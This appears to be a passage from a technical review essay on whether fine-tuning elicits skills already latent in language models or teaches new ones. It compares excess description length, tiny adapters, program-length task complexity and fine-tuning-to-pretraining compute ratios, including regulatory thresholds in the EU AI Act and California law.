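In the experiments, training only an adapter, the set of weights that LoRA adds, did significantly worse than training the whole model once the EDL per trainable parameter passed a threshold. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, this is about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and over a million in teaching.

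Tan and colleagues measured how much information adapters can store by training them to memorise random tokens. On a very small model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter after long training. The smallest kind of adapter stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter on two Qwen2.5 models, though these figures were still rising when training stopped.

Limited capacity could therefore explain the threshold for teaching, which is not far below these figures. It can't easily explain the threshold for elicitation, which is at least 20 times lower. Perhaps a very small adapter has room for the information but can't make the particular change needed. Donoway and colleagues list the reason for the thresholds as an open question.

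The thresholds may also depend on which layers the adapter is on, not just on how many parameters it has. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much information as adapters on the attention layers in Tan and colleagues' small model, and more than four times as much in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters.

### Learning rate, batches and order

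EDL depends on how the model was trained as well as on what it already knew. With a lower learning rate, the model with four examples might have first-pass losses of 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.8 bits, for a total of 9.6. If further epochs still brought the final loss down to 0.4, the EDL would be 8.0 bits instead of 3.4, even though the model, the examples and the final performance were the same.

Batching can have a larger effect, because every example in a batch is counted at the loss the model had before that training step. If the four examples form a single batch, each adds about 3.0 bits, and the EDL is 12.0 − 1.6 = 10.4 bits. With 64 examples in the batch, the EDL would be 64 × 2.6, or about 166 bits, even if one example would have been enough. Large batches can therefore make elicitation appear to need many more bits than it does.

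These problems affect the single-example result less. The number of bits needed to encode the example depends only on the starting model, so the learning rate and the number of epochs can affect only the final loss. But the choice of example and its length still matter.

Donoway and colleagues regard EDL's dependence on the training method as a feature, because some methods extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same method when comparing EDL figures. This is hard to do when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends a learning rate of 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, which is about 33 times lower. Using the same rate for both would probably make at least one learn badly, but using the best rate for each means the methods are no longer the same. The most informative approach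 would be to tune each separately and report how much the EDL varies across reasonable settings.

The order of the examples adds noise to the bit count. If the most informative example comes first, the later ones take fewer bits to encode. Donoway and colleagues show that order makes no difference on average for randomly drawn data, but any one run may be far from the average. Whitney and colleagues warn that the variation can be large for small datasets, which matter most for elicitation. One remedy is to repeat the calculation with the data in different orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also uses prequential coding, averages over 10 random reshuffles.

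Errors in the final loss matter more as the training set grows, because the formula multiplies that loss by n. With a thousand training examples, an error of 0.05 bits changes the EDL by 50 bits. This hardly matters if the EDL is 1,300 bits, but in a case of elicitation it could exceed the whole EDL.

### Which tokens to count

Donoway and colleagues recommend counting bits only for the tokens that show the skill, such as the final answer, so that learning the format doesn't inflate the count. Researchers can also teach the model the format beforehand, or show it in the prompt.

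Counting only the final answer works well when a model trains on short answers, but not when it trains on reasoning traces. Suppose the training example is a 5,000-token solution that ends in a three-digit number. The number alone adds about 10 bits if the model guesses evenly among the thousand possible answers, but reproducing the training would also require the trace. Leaving the trace out of the count would make almost any training on worked solutions look like elicitation.

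Counting the whole trace has the opposite problem. Many of its bits concern wording, so a model that gets better at predicting a teacher's usual phrases will have a higher EDL even if it gets no better at mathematics. Neither choice is neutral, so it would help to report both figures and check the result against accuracy on new problems.

### When loss and skill disagree

EDL should not be negative on average, since it would make little sense for a model to absorb fewer than zero bits. Donoway and colleagues prove this, but only by assuming that no training step is expected to increase the loss on new examples. They point out that the assumption can fail if the learning rate is too high, training goes on too long, or the model memorises its examples.

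It may also fail for some kinds of example but not others. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual examples as models learned to classify sentences. With LoRA, the loss rose on examples that human annotators had disagreed about and generally fell on clear ones. With full fine-tuning, it fell on both. Averaging the loss over all examples can hide such increases.

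The more basic difficulty is that a model can get better at a task while its loss gets worse. LIMA's loss on held-out answers rose while the answers it generated improved. The number of bits counted in the first pass was already fixed, so EDL on those held-out answers would have fallen. Some small Qwen models trained on 29 reasoning traces showed the reverse, getting better at predicting traces and worse at solving problems.

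Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures prediction, not understanding, and that it doesn't show how a model improved. For short answers with one correct form, skill should usually improve as loss falls. For chat and long reasoning, researchers need to measure skill separately.

EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning and other methods will need further work, so it can't yet measure how much a model learned from the single problem Wang and colleagues used.

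### No natural cut-off

The experiments found large differences between elicitation and teaching, but no single number of bits could separate the two for every task. Teaching a model the birthday of one invented person takes about 8.5 bits, because there are 365 possible dates. Unlocking a programming skill with one demonstration could take hundreds of bits, because the locked model initially tends to write much worse programs. Judged by bit count alone, teaching the new fact would look more like elicitation than unlocking the hidden skill would.

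An evaluator can partly address this by comparing the model with reference models on the same task. One could be a password-locked model known to have the skill, and another a model known to lack it. If the model under test needs about as many bits as the locked model, and far fewer than the other, that is reasonable evidence that its skill was latent. Many models will probably fall in between, since a model can already have part of the skill before fine-tuning.

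The result would still describe only the evaluator's training method. Someone with a better method or better examples might reach the same performance with fewer bits, so a high EDL doesn't prove that a skill is hard to obtain. To find the minimum information needed, researchers have to look for the shortest set of instructions that gets the model to the required score.

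## The shortest program that brings out a skill

One way to look for such instructions is to let training change only a few of a model's parameters. A few parameters can't store much of a skill, so if changing them turns a poor score into a good one, the model must already have had most of what the task requires.

### How few parameters are enough

Donoway also led an earlier conference paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), which tested this by training only a small random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families.

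A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. Suppose 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. If the share depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, n, the curve through these two points is

R(n) = 1 / (1 + (100/n)^0.64).

It gives 5% of the gap closed for one trained parameter, 19% for ten and 81% for a thousand, but it doesn't reach 99% until about 130,000. The paper treats each trained parameter as a way to access knowledge the model already has, and suggests that this relationship could help distinguish elicitation from teaching. A model that lacked the knowledge would presumably need many more parameters to store it.

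Selecting the parameters at random adds almost nothing to the length of the description, because a short seed for a random number generator can reproduce the selection. If the researchers had instead searched for the best 100 parameters out of 7 billion, describing their choice would have taken about 2,700 bits, more than the 1,600 bits that the 100 values take up at 16 bits each. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) also found that training randomly selected parameters was competitive with LoRA at similar parameter counts.

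Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the strongest patterns in each grid of weights, which a standard piece of linear algebra (singular value decomposition) can extract. It mixes those patterns using fixed random numbers and trains only the strength of each mixture:

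W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

W is the original grid, and U, Σ and V describe its strongest patterns. P₁ to Pᵤ are the random mixtures, and v₁ to vᵤ are the only trained numbers. Many grids can share the same trained numbers, so changing one number can shift weights throughout the model.

Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With 120 parameters, the score reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes a model absorb the wording of the examples as well as the method, and that a tiny adapter doesn't have room for both. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model already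 knows.

The starting score of 76% may be too low. In another of the paper's experiments, which trained on harder problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Most of the 15-point gain in the first experiment could therefore come from a test set-up that understated what the model could already do. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. The average score across six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

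Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change, for example towards longer answers. Two of their other findings fit this theory. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

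### What a few parameters change

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested tiny adapters on ten models. With up to four trained parameters, reinforcement learning changed the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points. Ordinary LoRA with tens of millions of parameters, however, raised Llama's and Mistral's GSM8K scores by about 19 points. The paper concludes that a useful change apparently exists for these models but lies outside the few random directions that TinyLoRA can move in. A failure with a tiny adapter is therefore weak evidence that a skill is missing.

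Qwen2.5-7B improved more. Before training, it solved 43.5% of MATH-500 when it sampled tokens at a temperature of 1, and 64.0% when it always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding). Training four parameters with reinforcement learning raised the sampled score by 6.9 points. Training them with a search method that needs only the share of problems solved, and no gradients, raised it by 10.3. The search method raised the greedy score by only about 2 points, and reinforcement learning finished about 3 points behind it. The four parameters seem mostly to have made the model's sampled answers more like its greedy ones. Even 256 parameters brought the sampled score only to about 60%. LoRA, with 81 million, brought it to 72%, which is above the original greedy score, so the larger adapter did more than remove the randomness.

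Tiny adapters can also work outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and a large LoRA adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it and rounded each trained number to one of five levels (about 2.3 bits). In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, the TinyLoRA version kept 84% to 97% of the large-adapter version's accuracy, though its adapter was on average about 15,000 times more compressible.

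They wanted short adapters because a short adapter can't memorise much. This lets them prove a lower limit on how well the model will do on new problems of the same kind. The main amount they have to subtract from its accuracy on the training problems is roughly

√(C · ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the length of the adapter in bits and m is the number of training problems. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, an adapter of 6,000 bits would cost about 7 percentage points and one of 60,000 bits about 21. An ordinary adapter of many millions of bits would cost more than 100 points, so the guarantee would be worthless. In the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's.

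Zhu and colleagues say that their method gives the base model "new capabilities". The guarantee shows that the gains are real and carry over to new problems, but not that the capabilities are new. If a few thousand bits can produce the gain, the base model probably supplied most of what the tasks require.

A small share of a model's parameters can still hold a lot of information. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a LoRA adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model matched the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, and argues that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already has. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.27% is about 19 million parameters, or 300 million bits at 16 bits each. That would be enough to store a large set of worked solutions, so the small percentage is not good evidence that training brought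 out a skill the model already had.

### Task complexity

Parameter counts, numbers of examples and prompt lengths can't be compared directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all three on one scale by turning each into a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits.

They define a task T by its possible inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The task complexity at score δ is the length of the shortest program that achieves at least that score on average:

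C(T, δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The program must be self-contained, so it can't look anything up. The complexity given a model, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that achieves the score when it can also use the model's weights, θ. The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

A model is adaptable to a task at size b and score δ if C(T, δ | θ) is at most b. For example, if a 5,000-bit program can use a model to solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems, the model is adaptable to that task at 5,000 bits and 70%.

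Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these terms to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model, but that with one, a fairly short program can achieve a fairly high score. They leave "fairly short" and "fairly high" undefined because they see no principled place to draw the line, and instead study how the best score rises with program length.

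Requiring the task to be complex without the model fixes a problem with EDL. Teaching a model an invented person's birthday takes so few bits that, under EDL, it looks like elicitation. But a program that prints the birthday is just as short without the model as with it. The difference in length is about zero, which correctly shows that the model contributed nothing. The same is true of any rule simple enough to write in a few lines of code.

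### Building and measuring the programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat a computer running Python as the machine, and build programs for it from examples, parameters or prompts.

A program based on examples contains a compressed training set. It decompresses one batch, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, and so on. It then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model. This is similar to how Alice sends Bob her training answers in the story about EDL, but the program must also contain the training questions. Its length includes every unpredictable detail of wording, whereas EDL subtracts an estimate of those bits.

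A parameter-based program contains a trained adapter and attaches it to the model. Its length in bits is the number of adapter parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, usually 16. The researchers also used a version of LoRA that learns how many parameters each layer needs and how precisely to store them.

A prompt-based program contains compressed text that it puts before every test question. The text is either a set of solved examples or, as in URIAL, a short explanation with two examples. In both cases, the model itself compresses the text.

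In each case the researchers add the size of the Python script, which ranges from 2,080 to 8,376 bits. They count only the length of the final program, not the data or computation used to find it. They try many settings and keep the programs that no other program beats on both length and score.

The experiments used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. All are open models with public training data. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

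| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | translation | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion | 58.4% |

Without adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU in translation. The result for Olmo 3 32B is the most striking. The program that raised its score to 72.2% takes 4,358 bits, but 2,952 of those are the script that runs the model with no adaptation, so the adaptation added only about 1,400 bits. That is less information than a page of ordinary text contains, and too little to hold a method for solving school mathematics problems from scratch.

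Prompts generally worked best among the shortest programs, examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Someone who argues from prompts and someone who argues from parameters may therefore be describing the same model at different target scores.

The figure of 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes) for SmolLM3 is weak evidence against elicitation, because the program was apparently a complete copy of the fine-tuned weights. The model's 3 billion parameters take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. A much shorter program should be able to produce the same weights by containing the training data and repeating the fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that the compressed GSM8K training data takes up about 30 million bits, which is more than a thousand times smaller.

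They make the same argument about an earlier method that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 this would still be 3 billion bits, or a hundred times the size of the data. SmolLM3 therefore probably did not need gigabytes of new information to reach 58.4%.

### Does the score have to stop rising?

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the superficial alignment hypothesis because accuracy kept rising as they added training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is the wrong test, because whether a short program is enough depends on the target score, and the last few points on a task may require an arbitrarily large amount of information. Olmo 3 32B needs a program of 4,358 bits to reach 72.2% on GSM8K, but one about 275 times as long to reach 78.4%. Even their longest programs did not score substantially above that, so a much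 higher score might require far more information.

This is a good reply to the claim that rising scores refute the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Unless a program length and a score are fixed in advance, supporters can point to the early gains, which need only a short program, and critics can point to the later gains on the same curve, which need a longer one. The two teams' results are compatible, and the teams disagree mainly about which part of the curve to call "superficial".

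The researchers respond similarly to Chen and colleagues, who counted knowledge as superficial only if training a model's final layer could bring it out. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, programs that used this method were longer and less accurate than the best ones. A change to the final layer is easy to describe in words, but it can take more bits to encode than a prompt that works better.

### Random, pretrained and post-trained models

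If the training examples taught school mathematics by themselves, they should also work on a model with no pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this with an Olmo 3 7B with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval, the random model reached 26.6% and the pretrained model 68.5%. The random model probably scored that high because a model can follow some rules, such as avoiding commas, without understanding the request.

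The random model also gives some information about how complex the task is without a pretrained model, which is otherwise very hard to estimate. A program can generate random weights from a short seed, so access to them barely shortens the program needed for the task. The 1.1% is therefore the result of a search for a program that could do school mathematics without pretraining, and the researchers did not find one. This is only weak evidence that no short program exists, because they tried only a few kinds of training and a cleverer approach might succeed.

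The comparison also can't show which part of pretraining mattered. A randomly initialized model can't read English, so it would fail a word problem even if the examples were enough to teach the mathematics to a model that can. A more informative comparison would use a model pretrained on ordinary text with the mathematics removed.

Post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8% and its best IFEval score from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also greatly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B had needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access.

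Post-training may instead have taught the models these tasks. Both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. To separate the two explanations, they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Mid-training may also have contributed. In most of their experiments, the pretrained model came from the end of the first stage of pretraining. If it did here too, the change includes everything SmolLM3 learned from a further 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training.

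A short program therefore shows that a model has a skill now, but not how the model acquired it. If a developer had just taught the model a completely new skill, a short prompt would then bring it out. The skill's origin may not matter to an evaluator testing a finished model, because the skill is available either way. But it does matter for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is about what comes from pretraining. The best evidence for that hypothesis is the short programs for models that had only been pretrained, such as the 4,358-bit program for Olmo 3 32B.

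### How much the measured lengths show

No procedure can compute task complexity exactly for every task, so a measured length is only an upper bound. If a 4,358-bit program works, the true complexity is at most 4,358 bits and may be much less. Some of the longer figures seem too high. Ordinary file compression shrank the models' weights by about 20%, but the researchers left this reduction out of their results because compression was slow. They also tried to find shorter programs by combining examples with a few trained parameters, but this did not improve on their best results. They say it is unclear whether those results are near the limit or this particular combination doesn't work well.

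This limits how useful the measure is for safety. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T, δ; θ) to judge whether releasing a model's weights would make a dangerous task easier, with a value close to zero meaning that the weights don't help. Finding a short program that uses the model for such a task is good evidence that the skill is easy to reach, at least if no short program can do the task without the model. But to show that a release is safe, an evaluator would have to show that no short program using the model can do the task, and an upper bound can't show that. The task's complexity without the model is no easier to estimate.

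The choice of machine also affects the shortest lengths. Switching from one general-purpose machine to another provably changes the complexity of every task by at most a constant, which is the same for all tasks but could be thousands of bits. That would hardly matter for a program of 25 million bits, but it could double or halve a figure of 4,358. Comparisons of very short programs should therefore use the same machine and similar scripts, and small differences in length mean little.

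Software libraries raise a related problem, because the researchers count them as part of the machine rather than the program. This is reasonable for the code that loads and trains a language model, which any user would already have. But someone could put an entire solution in a library and call it with one line. The researchers say they avoided this, and the most specialised library they used only compresses text. Others who use the measure would need to list the libraries they don't count, especially for programming or mathematics, where an ordinary library may do part of the task.

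Task complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program can contain the rules of chess and an algorithm that learns the game by playing against itself. By this measure, expert chess is a fairly simple task even without a pretrained model, although the program might need an enormous amount of computation to reach that level. Similarly, a short program could make a language model practise mathematics for months and check its own answers. Judged by the program's length, the skill would seem almost ready to use, even though the model had learned much of it while the program ran.

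A program's length also doesn't include the work of finding it. To find their 13 numbers, which take up only 26 bytes, Morris and colleagues had the model go through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or about 90,000 attempts, and had to try different learning rates. Finding the numbers required the problems, the answers and the computing power, but once they were published, anyone with the model and the code could use them.

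## Fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning may also indicate whether the model already had a skill. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, while fine-tuning can take minutes on a few. This difference might suggest that such a short run can only bring out what the model learned in pretraining. An evaluator could use this as a criterion by dividing fine-tuning compute by pretraining compute and treating the skill as latent if this compute ratio is small enough.

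Donoway and colleagues write that a latent capability may need only minimal data and compute to bring out. Treating a small share of compute as evidence that a skill was latent reverses this claim, so it also requires that teaching a new skill takes a lot of compute. *Continually self-improving AI* goes further and describes all post-training as "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides". This is a position, not a measurement, and it can't hold strictly for facts, since Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about events that happened after its pretraining data ended.

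### The ratio for LIMA

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For a large language model that uses all of its parameters on every token, training takes approximately

C = 6 · P · D,

where C is the number of FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats.

LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, so 15 epochs came to about 11.25 million. The base model, LLaMA 65B, has 65.2 billion parameters and was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). The formula gives 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for fine-tuning and 5.5 × 10²³ for pretraining, a ratio of about 8 in a million. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the two token counts. Touvron and colleagues put the pretraining time at about 21 days on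 2,048 chips. At the same speed, LIMA's fine-tuning would take about 14 seconds.

The true ratio is a little lower because Zhou and colleagues chose a version of the model from between the 5th and 10th epochs, which lowers it to between 2.7 and 5.4 in a million, and truncated texts at 2,048 tokens.

### Where to draw the line

The criterion needs a cut-off. Anthropic, two policy researchers and the European Commission have each published a figure for this kind of ratio, but none of them offers it as a test of whether a model had a particular skill before fine-tuning.

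Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required stricter safeguards for a model that could do certain dangerous things, either immediately or after post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. Post-training here included fine-tuning, prompting and giving the model tools. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its safety training within that budget, and it wanted a model's classification to reflect its "underlying knowledge and abilities". Newer versions have replaced this policy, most recently the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

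A budget of 1% of pretraining compute leaves plenty of room for teaching, although the phrase about underlying knowledge makes it sound like a test of elicitation. For LLaMA 65B, 1% of pretraining is 14 billion tokens, or about 140,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A model could learn a great deal of new chemistry from that much text. This isn't a flaw in the policy, which is about what a thief could make the model do with relatively little compute.

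Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, come closer to the criterion. They worried that a developer might avoid laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute by pretraining a model to just below the limit and then fine-tuning it heavily. They wanted regulators to count fine-tuning only when it was extensive enough to create new general capabilities, which they put at 14.4% of the original training compute, rounded up to 15%.

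The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it. In the law they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate that random variation in the loss is about 1%, so they require a fall of 2% to be confident of a real improvement. The compute needed for that is

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the original amount, or 14.4% more.

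This is the smallest change in a model's average loss that they could reliably detect, which is different from the smallest change that could teach a skill. As with EDL, a rare skill hardly affects the average. The scaling law also describes further training on general text, whereas a developer chooses fine-tuning data for a purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions in a footnote, citing a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

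### Large gains at small cost

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such improvements and compared them by compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

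One example is Minerva, a series of models that Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific and mathematical text. Touvron and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Minerva solved 14.1% of a set of competition problems, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 8.8%. PaLM models of every size were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so the 540-billion-parameter model took about 67 times as much compute to pretrain as the 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smaller model therefore raised its score more than increasing pretraining compute about 67-fold did.

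Davidson and colleagues' estimates for several techniques were:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Showing solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | none |
| Training GPT-3 to use a web browser | over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% |
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none in translation | 0.1% |
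| Training GPT-3 to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% |
| Training on cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and ran no experiments, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds because even the much larger model used for comparison did worse.

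For some rows, a large gain from little compute is probably elicitation. GPT-3 must have been able to interpret many instructions before anyone trained it to follow them. A bigger model without that training still tends to continue an instruction instead of following it, so more pretraining is a very inefficient way to fix the problem, which makes the compute-equivalent gain enormous.

But more pretraining can be an inefficient way to teach a subject. Suppose that one token in every thousand of LLaMA 65B's pretraining text was about organic chemistry, or 1.4 billion tokens. A developer would need another 1.4 trillion tokens of general text to show the model that much chemistry again, but only 1.4 billion tokens of chemistry text, which would take 0.1% of the compute. The model could learn just as much chemistry either way. Fine-tuning's share of compute is small here because most of the pretraining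 compute went to other subjects.

Minerva may be a case of this, since its models were fine-tuned on a large amount of mathematics. The calculator row fits neither explanation well, because part of the improvement came from the calculator. The measure also fails where the question matters most. If a model can't do a task at all without the new technique, there is no larger version to compare it with, and Davidson and colleagues give no figure.

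### Legal thresholds for modified models

Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model has duties such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model might become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

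If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, but a company that exceeds the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model also has to notify the Commission and assess the risks of the modified model.

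The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment showing that significant change begins at a third. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it set mainly with the future in mind. LIMA would have needed over 40,000 times as much fine-tuning compute to reach it.

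The rule assigns duties and is not evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches skills. A company could fine-tune LLaMA 65B on 400 billion tokens of new material, teach it a great deal, and still be below the threshold. If a model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and is not in the systemic-risk class, a company that knows this can use up to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune it. A company that can't find out the training compute has a fallback limit 50 times lower, although the same fine-tuning would have the same effect on the model.

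The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that they include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In 2026, a package called the Digital Omnibus also revised how the EU implements the Act. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* lists the main changes as delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations and wider restrictions on harmful uses. None of these is a new threshold for modified models.

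California sets its threshold by total compute instead of a ratio. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Fine-tuning with 10²⁵ operations would therefore put a model pretrained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ over the threshold, but not one pretrained with 10²⁵, even though it would double that model's total. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

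### Cheap teaching and expensive elicitation

Facts are the clearest example of how little compute it can take to teach a model something new. If a developer repeats an invented person's birthday 100 times in sentences of 20 tokens, the model trains on 2,000 tokens. For LLaMA 65B, that is about one token for every 700 million used in pretraining, yet the model can't have known the birthday before.

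This problem also arises with thousands of facts. Gekhman and colleagues taught a model 6,142 unfamiliar facts over 50 epochs. At roughly 20 tokens per question and answer, that comes to about 6 million tokens, around half of LIMA's total. Under any cut-off that counts LIMA as elicitation, that much training on new facts would also count as elicitation.

The amount of training is more informative when researchers compare similar items. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that how quickly a model learned the identifying code for a medical term depended strongly on whether it had already partly encoded the link between the two. This comparison doesn't need the compute ratio, because pretraining compute is the same for every term-code pair.

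Elicitation can also take a lot of compute, particularly with reinforcement learning. Suppose LLaMA 65B solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt takes 2,000 tokens. It would have to generate about 20 billion tokens to produce 10,000 correct solutions. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so this would use around 0.5% of the pretraining compute before any training on the solutions. That is about 600 times LIMA's ratio, for a skill that Li and Liu would say the model already had. Wang and colleagues' sail problem is a real case, where a prompt gave one model most of the gain that reinforcement learning did.

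### What longer pretraining does to the ratio

The ratio also changes when fine-tuning stays the same. The table shows what it would be if a developer fine-tuned other models on the same 11.25 million tokens as LIMA. The last two rows are unnamed models that the Commission uses as examples in its guidelines:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 38 in a million |
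| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 11 in a million |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 8 in a million |
| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | 18 trillion | 0.6 in a million |
| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | 36 trillion | 0.3 in a million |

The last two models are similar in size, but the ratio for one is half that for the other. The ratio falls by a factor of 120 between GPT-3 and the last model. As developers pretrain their models for longer, a fixed cut-off would therefore class more fine-tuning as elicitation.

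A supporter of the criterion could reply that this is correct, because a model that has read more text probably has more skills to bring out. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence for this by comparing models before and after post-training. Before post-training, some models with more pretraining compute scored lower than models with less. The best scores reached after post-training rose much more consistently with pretraining compute. Pretraining compute therefore predicted a model's potential better than the base model's own score did.

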